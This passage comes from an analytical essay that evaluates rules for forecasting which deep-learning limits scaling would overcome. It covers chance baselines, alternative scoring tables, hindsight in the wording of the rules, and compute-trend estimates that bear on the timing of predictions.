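The two-question rule sorts eight of the twelve limits correctly, the same number as the baseline prediction that nothing falls. The baseline is right only about the eight limits that did not fall, while the rule is right about three of the four that fell and five of the eight that did not. The rule's four misses are natural changes in images, new combinations, abstract puzzles and learning after deployment.

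The last of these is the most serious error because, under the rule, the limit should have disappeared, but it persisted. Researchers could easily produce sequences of tasks for a network to learn one after another, and they accepted average scores, but they lacked a training method that added new skills without damaging old ones. The architecture rule correctly predicted that the limit would persist because critics had named memory that keeps learning as a missing part.

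### How much the scores depend on the scoring

Eight hits out of twelve could easily be luck. The two-question rule calls "falls" six times, and three of those six limits fell. If someone picked six of the twelve limits at random, the chance of including at least three of the four that fell would be

[C(4,3) × C(8,3) + C(4,4) × C(8,2)] / C(12,6) = 252/924

or about 27%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The adversary rule's record of catching all four with nine calls of "falls" has a 25% chance of happening at random.

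Even these figures depend on treating the twelve limits as independent, which they are not. The same general-purpose language models overcame all four limits that fell, so one correct guess about language models could count as four correct predictions. If those four limits counted as a single case, the prediction "nothing falls" would be right in eight cases out of nine.

The scores also depend on how the six narrowed limits are treated and on the date. The table gives the number of hits under four ways of scoring.

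| Rule | Late 2026, narrowed counts as not fallen (of 12) | Late 2026, narrowed counts as fallen (of 12) | Late 2026, narrowed left out (of 6) | End of 2023, narrowed counts as not fallen (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Adversary | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Architecture | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Architecture with tools | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Two questions | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Everything falls | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
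| Nothing falls | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The last column lists commonsense questions as narrowed at the end of 2023, because GPT-4 still scored below people on WinoGrande. Mathematics counts as fallen by then, because the best score on the MATH benchmark was well above an ordinary student's. The column lists abstract puzzles as persisting.

In 2023, the architecture rule would have looked clearly better than the adversary rule. Three years later the adversary rule was ahead, although neither rule had changed. The order could reverse again, or the adversary rule could extend its lead. If the limits on natural changes in images, new combinations and robot manipulation were all overcome, the adversary rule would be right about ten of the twelve limits.

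Some individual judgements are also disputable. A programmer in 2019 could have written generators for grid puzzles, which would turn the two-question rule's miss on puzzles into a hit. A sceptic could argue against the rule that commonsense cases were not easy to produce, because people had to write the WinoGrande questions by hand, or that captioned pictures were easy enough to collect to cover false statements about images. Depending on these three judgements, the rule scores between six and nine.

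### Wording chosen afterwards

Hindsight affects the wording of the rules as well as the judgments made with them. For example, Karpathy emphasized collecting data in 2017, but in a later passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task. On this account, a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

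This later version fits mathematics much better. Someone who asked in 2019 only whether people had already collected enough examples might have doubted that mathematics had enough, since even the MATH benchmark, released in 2021, contained just 12,500 problems. Adding "or a program can generate them" to the coverage rule avoids this mistake. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's exception for Go shows that the idea was available in 2017, but few readers would have picked it out of a list of eight criteria.

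The second question may have a similar problem. "Does use demand success on every input?" separates exams from attacks neatly, partly because researchers have spent years studying that difference. In 2019 someone could just as reasonably have asked whether a task changes over time or whether users need an explanation, since both were on the same list of limits. A fairer test would apply the two questions to limits documented in 2026 and wait to see which ones scaling fixes.

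### No rule gives a date

A forecaster could use the rules to predict which limits will fall, but predicting when also required knowing how fast developers would scale up. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, discussed OpenAI's estimate that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI expected that this growth could continue for several more years, since the largest training runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars.

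Carey was more doubtful. As *On AI and Compute* summarizes the argument, most of the growth came from higher spending, because computation per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so even the largest companies could keep up the pace for only about two and a half years. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* drew another pessimistic conclusion from the same data: if computation had grown faster than people realized, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought.

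Growth in training compute did slow. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas the old trend implied about ten. Across the deep learning era, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* puts the doubling time at six months, compared with about 20 months before that era.

These differences greatly change the predicted dates. Suppose a forecaster in December 2019 knew that a limit would disappear once training runs used 16,000 times as much computation, which is 14 doublings. At one doubling every 3.5 months, the limit would disappear in January 2024. At one every six months, it would disappear in December 2026, and at one every 20 months, in 2043.

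### A forecast from December 2019

At the end of 2019, a careful reader could still have made four forecasts that published work supported and that proved right. Average scores on language tests would keep rising as models and training text grew. Computers would improve quickly at mathematics that a program can check. Attackers would still be able to fool image classifiers, and robots would handle objects much less well than language models handled text.

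The reader could even have estimated the growth. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, from September 2019, calculated that reaching experts' target accuracies in language, speech and image recognition would require 33 to 971 times as much data and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. It projected models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, appeared the next year.

The scale of the effort would have seemed less plausible. The same paper estimated that such training would take decades to centuries on the systems of the time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) used similar trends to argue that deep learning would not reach its targets. Even in its more optimistic projection, cutting the ImageNet error rate to 5% would take 100,000 times more computation, so the paper called for fundamentally different designs. Some experts already saw a slowdown. Marcus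 quotes Chollet as saying in December 2017 that returns were diminishing on most of the problems where deep learning had made the greatest difference, such as vision and speech.

The generality of the resulting models would have been even harder to foresee. All four rules treat each limit separately, as if every skill needed its own examples or its own missing part. Under the coverage rule, 1,000 hand-made puzzles were too few to learn from, and there was no reason to expect that a model trained mostly on text and code would have skills that helped with them. The rule also gave no reason to expect that language models would control robots, as they now do.

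The rules also don't account for difficulty. The coverage rule makes the same prediction for a school exercise as for the Riemann hypothesis, because a program can check an answer to either. By December 2019, the best network in Saxton and colleagues' tests had earned an E on school exam papers, so even someone who trusted the rule on mathematics would probably have been thinking of school exercises.
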